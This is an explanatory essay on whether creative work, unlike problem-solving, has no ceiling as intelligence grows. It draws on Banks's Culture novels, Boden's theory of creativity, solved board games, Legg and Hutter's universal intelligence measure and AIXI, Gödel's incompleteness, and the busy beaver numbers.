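# Whether creative activity has a ceiling as intelligence grows

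## What would count as a ceiling

Whether creative activity has a ceiling is a question about what a mind far more intelligent than any human would have left to do. Many tasks have a best possible result, such as full marks on a spelling test or the shortest route between two towns on a road map. Someone who already spells every word correctly can't do better on the test by being more intelligent. Some writers hold that creative work is different, because a mind could go on composing, inventing and building worlds, and enjoying the results, however intelligent it became. The asymmetry claim is that problem-solving has a ceiling but creating and enjoying do not.

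The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) imagined minds for whom the claim is true. His Culture novels describe a society without scarcity, in which artificial intelligences called Minds run ships and artificial worlds with millions or billions of inhabitants. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes how the Minds in *Excession* (1996), when they are not busy with ships or alien civilisations, retreat of their own accord to invented universes with altered physical laws, which they call the Irreal or the Infinite Fun. In a passage quoted in Reactor's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (2015), the Minds sometimes set up the conditions for life, sometimes let a universe run to see whether life appears unaided, and sometimes rule life out and get other kinds of "bizarrely fabulous complication".

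The Minds also have a great deal of time to fill. Fetlińska notes that a drone, a much simpler machine than a Mind, needs only 1,853 milliseconds to check its own systems, scan its surroundings and deliver a monologue, and that a month feels to a drone like a string of life sentences. A fast mind would quickly exhaust any limited stock of amusements. Banks stipulates that there are always more universes and that the Minds keep liking them, so the novel illustrates the asymmetry claim but is not evidence for it.

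### Three meanings of "ceiling"

A performance ceiling is the best possible result on a fixed task or measure, such as full marks on a spelling test, which no greater intelligence can beat. Exhaustion means that no new items of a kind are left. Jane Austen completed six novels, and someone who has read all six has run out of them, however well she reads. Diminishing worth means that new items remain, but each adds less value than the one before. A tourist can take two hundred different photographs of the same sunset, but the last hundred add almost nothing to the album.

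An activity can have a ceiling in one of these senses but not in another. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden remarks that people have made every possible move in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) countless times. The number of possible moves in chess is also finite, but astronomically large. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that both games have an optimal way of playing, at least in theory. So chess has a performance ceiling, but two players who had reached it could still play a game that nobody had played before.

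An endless supply of things can still be worthless. The whole numbers never run out, but few people would find a long list of them interesting. Hutter mentions a library that contains all possible books, which has zero information content because the very short description "every book" covers all of it. A visitor would still have to find the few volumes worth reading.

Exhaustion also depends on who an idea must be new to. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that nobody in history has had before (historical creativity). A civilisation could use up everything historically new in a field while its younger members still had ideas that were new to them. A mind that lived indefinitely and forgot nothing could eventually run out of both kinds of novelty in that field.

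### Given tests and chosen tests

A problem comes with a test for whether it has been solved. A locksmith's key has to open the lock, whatever the locksmith thinks of it. Makers face some tests like this too, since a chair has to bear a person's weight and a sonnet has to have fourteen lines. But a maker also decides, at least in part, what the thing should be good for, and can change her mind while making it.

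Boden's essay describes two uses of evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their own rules, keep the best results and breed the next generation from them. Biochemists who use such programs to design molecules can often state what makes a molecule good, so the program can do the selecting itself. When artists used them to evolve images, as of 2010, a person had to pick the winners because nobody could state the aesthetic values clearly enough. Boden adds that these values vary across cultures and over time, and that people dispute them.

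This supports the asymmetry claim only if the standards are open to choice or revision. A standard that is hard to put into words can still be fixed, and a more intelligent mind might be able to state it where people have failed.

Hutter argues that rationality is hard, perhaps impossible, to define without a goal. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which he takes to cover creativity, planning and problem-solving. On that view a composer is pursuing a goal, and once the goal is fixed, her work can have a best possible result, just as a game of chess can. If anything escapes the ceiling, it is the choice of goal. Hutter asks who would set the goals of superintelligent agents, and answers that in a society where they compete, agents that want computing resources will spread and the others will perish. A mind that came out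 of such a competition might have no interest in the Infinite Fun.

### Combining, exploring, changing the rules

How much a maker can choose depends on the sort of making. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's examples include collage, poetic imagery, and William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. She says a computer can produce new combinations "until kingdom come", but few of them will interest anybody. A program called JAPE did better. It fitted words from a network of more than 30,000 items into nine types of punning riddle ("What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar"). Boden rates the results as good enough for a Christmas cracker. Anyone who has read a few dozen can guess how the next thousand would be received, so each new riddle is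 worth less long before the program runs out of them.

Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space, such as a school of painting, a national cuisine or a theory of chemical molecules. Mostly unspoken rules determine what belongs to the style, and the explorer finds out what they allow. Most of what professional artists and scientists do is exploratory. A conceptual space can be finite but too large to explore fully. For example, with eight words per line and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^448 possible texts the length of a sonnet, nearly all of them gibberish.

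Transformational creativity changes one or more of a style's rules, which makes possible ideas that the old style excluded. For example, the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms excluded the idea that benzene is a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed a ring, and his proposal opened up aromatic chemistry, which occupied chemists for many years.

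Transformation matters most to the question of exhaustion, because a maker who has used up one style can move to another. It is less clear whether this helps without limit. Some critics hold that transformation is only exploration one level up. Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay, gives the example of rugby. Players look for new tactics within the rules, while the International Rugby Board rewrites the rules. But the Board has its own guiding concerns, such as the players' safety and an attractive game, so it is exploring a space of possible rulebooks. Boden answers this line of criticism in a 2009 article by distinguishing explorers, who leave the initial rules of their space alone, from transformers, who alter some of them. She concedes that the distinction isn't sharp, since any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't before. If Bundy is right, a change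 of style gives the maker a larger space, but someone still has to show that the larger space has no end.

### Worth as a means and worth for its own sake

A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having for its effects, and final value when it is worth having for its own sake. People want a vaccine, for example, because they want to stay well. Hearing a favourite song is worth something even if it leads to nothing else.

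Many philosophers use "intrinsic value" for the same idea, and Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, list "in itself" and "for its own sake" among its traditional descriptions. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a proposal to distinguish intrinsic from final value. A thing's intrinsic value would depend on its internal properties, whereas its final value would be its value as an end, whatever that value depends on. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, opposes this change, arguing that final value is either the old notion of intrinsic value under another name or a poor candidate for the basic concept of value theory.

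The dispute sounds remote from making universes, but another of Banks's novels, *Look to Windward* (2000), shows where it bites. In the episode that The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* retells, the Culture's citizens could experience a concert in simulation just as vividly as the audience in the stadium. They want seats so badly, all the same, that they reinvent money in order to trade for them. The music would sound the same either way, so the extra worth has to come from the experience's relation to the world, from having really been there. If people are right to care about that, an invented universe could be every bit as intricate as a real one and still be worth less. (The Minds of *Excession* evidently don't feel this way.)

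The asymmetry claim requires creating to have final value, meaning that it is worth doing for its own sake. If creating were worth doing only because it is useful, it would lose its point once every need was met, as in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a solved world, where no practical task needs human effort.

### The argument in four premises

The asymmetry claim can now take the form of an argument:

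1. A fixed problem has a best solution.
2. Creation has no best product.
3. New products remain available without end.
4. A far more intelligent mind would still find them worth having.

From these it is supposed to follow that greater intelligence eventually gains nothing in problem-solving, while creating and enjoying go on being worthwhile.

Some fixed problems have no best solution. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. There is no best number to name, because a higher one always exists. A best solution is guaranteed if the number of options is finite, and otherwise only under some further condition. Board games with finitely many positions are therefore a clean test of the premise that a fixed problem has a best solution. AIXI, an uncomputable agent that by definition has the highest possible score on a general measure of intelligence, tests whether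 the same idea applies to problem-solving as a whole.

The premise that creation has no best product is hard to defend within a fixed form. There are finitely many sonnets of a given length in a given vocabulary, so if a single scale of merit ranked them all, at least one would have no superior. A defender of the premise can reply that there is no single scale, because makers partly choose the standards by which their work is judged, or that makers are free to move on to other forms. But even if there is no best work, improvement can still have a limit. In a series of works worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each is better than the last and none is the best, but the tenth is already within a thousandth of the limit of 1, so all later improvements together add less than that. Music and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's model of a curious learner both bear on the premise. In that model,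 how interesting a thing is depends on what the observer has already learned.

Music is also a test of whether new products remain available without end, since composers draw on a limited stock of notes. Artificial worlds allow an experiment on the same premise, in which someone sets the rules, starts the program and watches whether new things keep appearing. The size of the accessible universe limits how much anyone can make or experience, however many works are mathematically possible. If mathematical problems never run out, problem-solving has an endless supply as well, even though each problem has an answer that nobody can improve on. The argument unfairly compares a single problem with the whole future output of makers, since a single commission with a fixed brief may have a best response too.

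The remaining premise is that a far more intelligent mind would still find new products worth having. I think it is the hardest of the four to settle.

Enjoyment alone is too weak a test of whether more creative activity is worth having. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer alters his own mind so that carving table legs fascinates him, and he carves 162,329 of them. *Complex Novelty*, an essay in Eliezer Yudkowsky's series on "fun theory", objects that he might as well have altered himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe. A mind that can edit its own tastes could make any activity pass the test, so "worth having" has to mean more than "liked".

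Banks's own explanation of why his machines stay interested also depends partly on how he built them. In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, he writes that the Culture's machines are designed to want to experience and understand things, and to find their own thinking rewarding. He also writes that interest comes from the unknown, and that a perfectly understood universe would repel any self-respecting AI. The galaxy interests the machines because they know its laws well but know little about what it contains. A more intelligent mind can foresee more of what follows from a set of laws, including laws it has written itself, so greater intelligence might gradually remove the ignorance that makes the pastime worthwhile.

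Minds also differ in what they can enjoy. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats this as a problem of mapping which non-boring activities are open to each type of mind. Schmidhuber's account of a learner formally describes when novelty stops being interesting, which provides a test of the premise about lasting worth. Philosophers have also used imagined lives to explore the question. Elina Makropulos's extended life ends in boredom, while Bernard Suits's Grasshopper defends playing games when nothing needs doing. Yudkowsky's fun theory and Bostrom's solved world are the most directly relevant, since both concern what minds beyond the human level would have reason to value.

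Problem-solving and creating overlap. Kekulé's question about the structure of benzene had a right answer, and he found it by changing the rules of a style. More intelligence can't make a valid proof more valid, but a mathematician may have to invent new concepts to find a hard proof, and her colleagues may look for a shorter or more illuminating one long after everyone accepts the theorem.

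## Board games and AIXI: where problem-solving has a best possible performance

If every problem has a best solution, a mind could in principle reach a point where more intelligence would not help it. Hutter makes the case for such a point using three worlds.

In the simplest world, the inhabitants only play tic-tac-toe. They try to win, or at least draw. Many strategies get the best possible result, and a program can learn one by playing against itself. An inhabitant who has learned one would not play any better with a computer a million times faster.

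If the inhabitants play chess instead, the optimal strategy is to follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. Hutter considers this computation infeasible in practice, though he says the universe might contain enough matter for an optimal chess player, but probably not for an optimal Go player. Chess programs can keep getting closer to the optimum without reaching it.

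The last world Hutter considers is the real one, which has a far greater variety of tasks. He uses a measure of intelligence that he developed with the computer scientist Shane Legg, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. AIXI, which is uncomputable, has the top score, but machines could get closer and closer to it, as in chess. Hutter says that the theory, taken at face value, puts an upper bound on intelligence. Minds that had reached that bound could differ only in their speed and in the information available to them.

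Anyone can check the claim about tic-tac-toe by hand. The claim about chess holds because the game is finite, and researchers have found the optimum in other games that are far too large to solve by hand. The claim about the real world depends on how Legg and Hutter define the score, so it needs the most scrutiny.

### Solving a game from the end

One way to find perfect play is to start from the end of the game and work backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one or two matches can take them all and win. A player facing three has to leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player facing four can win by taking one and leaving three. The same reasoning for larger piles shows that the player to move can force a win unless the number of matches is a multiple of three.

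In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) applied the same idea to checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board), which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Their program worked out the result of every position with one piece, then with two, and so on. By 2005 it had covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

A separate search ran forwards from the start of the game until it met this database. It could skip most of the game. For example, if White has one reply that holds Black to a draw, Black's move can't force a win, so the search doesn't need to examine White's other replies. The forward search took very roughly 10^14 steps, a tiny fraction of the number of positions. It proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and it produced a program that never loses with either colour.

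The best human players had already come close to this ceiling. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that checkers was a draw. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. When the team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human analysis.

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no strategy for achieving it. A weak solution, such as the checkers proof, adds a strategy that secures this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

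Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution for Othello, which has an estimated 10^28 positions. He changed how an existing program, Edax, searches, and had it estimate the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. From these he chose 2,587 that would together settle the game if the estimates were right. Proving those results meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares on a company supercomputer. The answer was again a draw, as expert players had predicted.

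Takizawa says his result only just meets the criteria for a weak solution, because some positions need a lot of computation during play. He concedes that a hardware fault could have corrupted a calculation. But most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and he thinks an error would be very unlikely to change the result. He also published the code and data so others can repeat the calculations.

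### Getting more out of a solved game

Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that once a game like checkers has been solved, no further improvement in performance is possible. This is true of the result a player can guarantee, but a player could still get better results against opponents who make mistakes.

Takizawa's program never loses, but he doesn't promise that it will take advantage of a blunder, so another program could also never lose and yet win more often. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program of this kind for an old board game in which players try to form rows of three. When a position is drawn, the program steers towards the kind of draw that is hardest for an opponent to hold. When it steers towards one such kind of draw in the standard game, its opponent almost always makes a mistake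 before reaching the draw, and the program wins.

So a player who already plays perfectly can still gain from understanding her opponent. Her performance still has a ceiling, but it depends on whom she is playing. If the opponent's habits are fixed and the game is finite, some strategy has the highest average result against him. That strategy may do poorly against someone else, so "perfect play" fully describes the task only when the task is to avoid losing.

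People can also change the game. Checkers players found the standard starting position boring, so tournament organisers choose the first three moves at random. Schaeffer and colleagues needed results for only 19 of the roughly 300 such openings to solve the standard game, so their proof doesn't give the exact value of every opening a tournament player may face.

### Chess, Go and larger boards

Nobody has solved chess. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that it has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but thinks this might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

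Because chess hasn't been solved, it is hard to say how close the best programs are to perfect play. Ratings only compare players with one another. A long run of draws between two programs could mean that both are playing perfectly or that both are missing the same winning ideas.

Beating the best human player easily doesn't show that a Go program plays perfectly. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Ke Jie said afterwards that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go", but AlphaGo Master wasn't perfect either. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later.

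The matches game has one simple rule that works for a pile of any size, but there is no known rule like this for Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the first player can always win at Hex, but that nobody knows how on large boards.

Chess and Go can also be played on larger boards, and each finite board has its own best play. But a table of perfect moves for one size of board doesn't cover the next, and the tables soon become too large for any computer to store. Each point on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so a 9 × 9 board allows about 4 × 10^38 arrangements of stones (including some that the rules forbid), and the usual 19 × 19 board allows about 2 × 10^172. Performance can therefore have a ceiling on every board while a more intelligent player still has something to gain, because there is always a larger board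 on which nobody plays perfectly.

A cleverer method can save an enormous amount of hardware, even when it can't make a hard problem easy. The solved games suggest that Yampolskiy is too pessimistic when he argues that, for some classes of problem, which computers can only solve approximately, any improvement will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. Takizawa needed to search far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted, and he credits the way he configured the search. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that even a perfectly efficient forward search without their database would take about 10^21 steps, some ten million times as many as their own forward search.

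### How people played after the machines won

Human Go became less repetitive in the first years after superhuman programs appeared, though the reverse might have been expected if high-level play had little left to discover. *Computers and chess masters* summarises several studies, including one in which Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

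The programs seem to have caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the new programs with players in the Korean Army who didn't, and only the players with access improved significantly.

In a later study, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that human moves became more novel after the new programs arrived, and that this increase went together with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the same research as finding a remarkable increase in opening innovation in human games between 2018 and 2021. It also reports that the programs are now ubiquitous in serious study and that the publicity has made Go more popular.

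Other evidence shows players converging. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed human Go games from the past 300 years. Its choices matched the human moves increasingly often over time, with a steep rise after 2017, when such a program became available to the public. This may be because people copy the program's moves and pass them on to one another.

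These findings are compatible because a move can be new to human play and also be the move that every program recommends. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats move 37 as an example of knowledge found only in machines, and explores ways to teach such knowledge to people. As people learn it, their play becomes more novel by human standards and more like the machine's.

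So the burst of novelty may have been a period of catching up. That fits with the gain in quality levelling off within two years, though players could keep finding new moves without getting better. The studies concern people who play well below the best programs. They show that a stronger player can help weaker ones find new ways to play, but not whether anything new would interest a player who had nothing left to learn from anyone.

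### A score for every agent

Hutter's last world needs a measure that covers every kind of task, which Legg and Hutter give in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework, an agent acts in an environment that returns observations and rewards, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game or test fits this pattern. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads.

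An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where:

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including random ones, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
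- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for most of the score.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They choose a type of machine on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. If each bit of a program is chosen by tossing a coin, a particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, which is also its weight. Two different programs can't both come up, because neither is the beginning of the other, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. Since no agent can expect more than 1 in any environment, no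 agent can score more than 1 overall.

A toy example with three environments shows how the weights work. In the simplest, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The others are tic-tac-toe and chess. (The program lengths are unrealistically short, and the rewards are invented.)

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | General learner's reward |
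|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 7/8 | 0.25 | 0.575 |

The specialist plays perfect chess and still gets less than half the learner's score. Similarly, Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else.

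AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, and gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates these probabilities with each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, adds that the theory assumes infinite computing resources.

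Even AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and gives the player the note for saying yes. Any intelligent player is saying yes every time by the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI's score is the best possible average across environments for an agent that doesn't know in advance which one it is in.

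### Whether the top score is a ceiling

An intelligence score that can't exceed 1 may reflect the choice of scale rather than a limit on intelligence. Hutter considers replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I). This keeps every agent in the same order but removes the upper limit, since 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000.

In some cases the new scale is more natural. Suppose I is a player's chance of getting through a game without losing. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games she plays up to and including her first loss. Improving from 0.99 to 0.999 raises that average from 100 games to 1,000, which is a huge improvement if a loss is a disaster.

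Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 seems to make an agent only slightly more intelligent. But he adds that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive. So a maximum score doesn't settle how much the last gains below it matter. The rescaling makes no difference in tic-tac-toe, where a player can reach the top score.

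The choice of reference machine causes more trouble, because it can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Suppose a machine has the rules of chess wired in, so that chess takes one bit to describe and the alternating buttons take three. In the toy example, the specialist's score then rises to 0.55 and the learner's falls to 0.35, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter recognized this problem in 2007, but expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. Later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". Legg's thesis had also cited a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment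 and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every possible way of behaving is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from even the worst agent.

Changing the machine does much less harm when the task is only to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that for a predictor working on a computable sequence, the change alters the number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount. A predictor finds out the right answer after every guess, while an agent learns only what happened after the action it took. Some actions, like saying yes in the thirteenth round, leave the agent no chance to learn from the mistake. The obvious fix is to allow only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

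There is still a ceiling. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the maximum score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. So each choice of reference machine sets a maximum score, but no single agent reaches the maximum for every choice. This result is too weak for Hutter's argument if "maximally intelligent" is supposed to describe the agent alone, and not the agent together with a choice of weights.

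The limit on total reward matters most for the comparison with creative work. Legg and Hutter needed to keep totals finite, because otherwise an agent that earned 1 in every round forever would have the same infinite total as one that earned 0.5. They considered making later rewards count for less at a fixed rate, but any particular rate would have been arbitrary, so they allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

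A composer who lived forever and earned a reward for each new piece could never earn more than 1 in total, so the rewards would have to shrink towards zero, however good her music was. The measure therefore assumes that an endless career has diminishing worth. That is a reasonable way to make the mathematics work, but it isn't evidence that creative work has a ceiling, because the definition would impose one on any activity.

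AIXI also doesn't choose its goals, since its rewards come from the environment. It explores only when the information is likely to bring more reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI gets no bonus for novelty and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. In a universe like those that Banks's Minds invent, AIXI would learn how to collect the reward and then stop exploring, unless the reward was for exploring. It models how well an agent could pursue a goal but doesn't address which goals are worth pursuing.

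### What limits a mind far below the top

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter and work mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote a report on artificial superintelligence. They use the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if many systems work together. They place AIXI at the top of the scale, as a limit that real systems can approach but never reach. Progress toward it could be slow, because brute-force methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step up in intelligence, though more sophisticated methods exist.

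They also list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Limit | How it restricts a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light and the energy cost of computing restrict every computer |
| Real time | An experiment on a living body or an economy takes as long as it takes, unless someone can simulate it accurately enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be built at all |
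| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what anyone can predict or control |
| Complexity theory | Some problems need an impractical amount of computation, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem limit what anyone can prove or compute |

Most of these limits would hold back even a mind that reasoned perfectly. A doctor who has designed the best possible drug trial still has to wait for the patients to get better or worse. On tasks like this, extra intelligence can stop helping long before anyone reaches the best logically possible result.

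Genewein and colleagues caution that the list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve feats such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The limits from complexity theory, for instance, often describe the hardest cases of a problem, while approximate solutions to the cases that come up in practice often need far less computation. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through its thousand stops if it can quickly find one that is almost as short.

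## Mathematics: whether the problems run out

Nobody can improve on the right answer to a yes-or-no question in mathematics, but a mathematician who has answered one can go on to the next. If there is always another question worth asking, problem-solving differs less from creating than the asymmetry claim suggests.

### Why no set of axioms settles every question

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. One axiom of arithmetic, for example, says that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. In the early twentieth century, many mathematicians hoped to find a foundation from which they could prove every mathematical truth. Spektrum's *Fleißige Biber* recounts that Kurt Gödel ended that hope in 1931.

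Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, contains no contradiction and can be listed by a computer. For every such set, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

Alan Turing found a related limit on computers a few years later. Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no single program can do this for every program.

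Suppose someone claims to have written a program, Forecast, that correctly predicts whether any program will eventually stop. Another program, Contrary, could run Forecast on Contrary's own code, then run forever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". Either way, Forecast's prediction about Contrary is wrong.

Incompleteness follows quickly from the halting problem. Suppose a set of axioms had only true consequences and settled, for every program, whether it stops. A computer could go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one showing that a given program stops or one showing that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, so no such axioms exist.

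bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives an argument of this kind that produces a particular unprovable truth. Imagine a program that lists the consequences of some axioms and stops if it reaches the statement "this program never stops". If it did stop, the axioms would have a false consequence. So if the axioms have only true consequences, the program never stops, and the statement is true but nobody can prove it from those axioms.

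Anyone who follows this argument can add the missing statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged set then has a missing statement of its own. The task of printing only true statements about which programs never stop therefore has no best possible program, unlike checkers, which has a best possible player. Given any such program, someone can always write a better one that prints all the same statements and one more.

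### The busy beaver

In 1962 the Hungarian mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a competition. The entrants are Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each machine has a few states, which work like lines in a list of instructions. The current state and the symbol on the tape determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Every machine starts on a tape full of zeros. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops.

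With one state, the machine either stops at once or moves to another zero, where it has to do the same thing again, forever. So S(1) is 1. With two states, the longest run that stops comes from these rules:

| State | If the symbol is 0 | If the symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Keep the 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Stop |

The machine starts in state A. It writes a 1 and moves right, then writes another 1 and moves left, back to where it began. It moves left past the first 1 to a 0, writes a 1 and moves left again, then writes a 1 and moves right. It is now in state B on a 1, so it stops. This takes six steps, counting the stop.

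Mathematicians know only five of these numbers:

| States | S(n) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 107 | Brady |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge collaboration |

Anyone who knew every S(n) could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a five-state machine ever stops, for example, they could run it for 47,176,870 steps, and if it was still going, it would never stop. So no program can calculate S(n) for every n.

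*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how hundreds of people, most of them with no academic post, worked out the value together online. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was proving that any five-state machine that runs longer never stops. There are about 16.7 trillion sets of rules for five states, but many differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never reaches. Leaving out these duplicates reduced the total to 181,385,789 machines.

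The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises a pattern that guarantees a machine will run forever. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step). Coq experts later reviewed it. In July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, most of it with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude.

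Any fixed set of consistent axioms can prove the values of only finitely many busy beaver numbers. For any such set, there is a machine that searches through every proof from the axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose it has 500 states. If someone could prove the value of S(500) from the axioms, they could in principle run the machine for that many steps, see that it hadn't stopped, and conclude that it never would. They would have used the axioms to prove that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The argument also covers every larger number of states, because a machine can have states that it never uses.

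Yudkowsky's fun theory appeals to the same numbers, since they guarantee a supply of questions that no fixed method can use up.

### The sixth number and the limits of set theory

Nobody knows S(6), but it is enormous. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) explains that the 2022 lower bound already had more digits than there are atoms in the universe. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys found a machine in June 2025 that runs for far longer. Its running time can be described with towers of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on. The value of a tower about eight tens high gives the height of a second tower, and the value of the second gives the height of a third. The value of the third tower is roughly the machine's running time.

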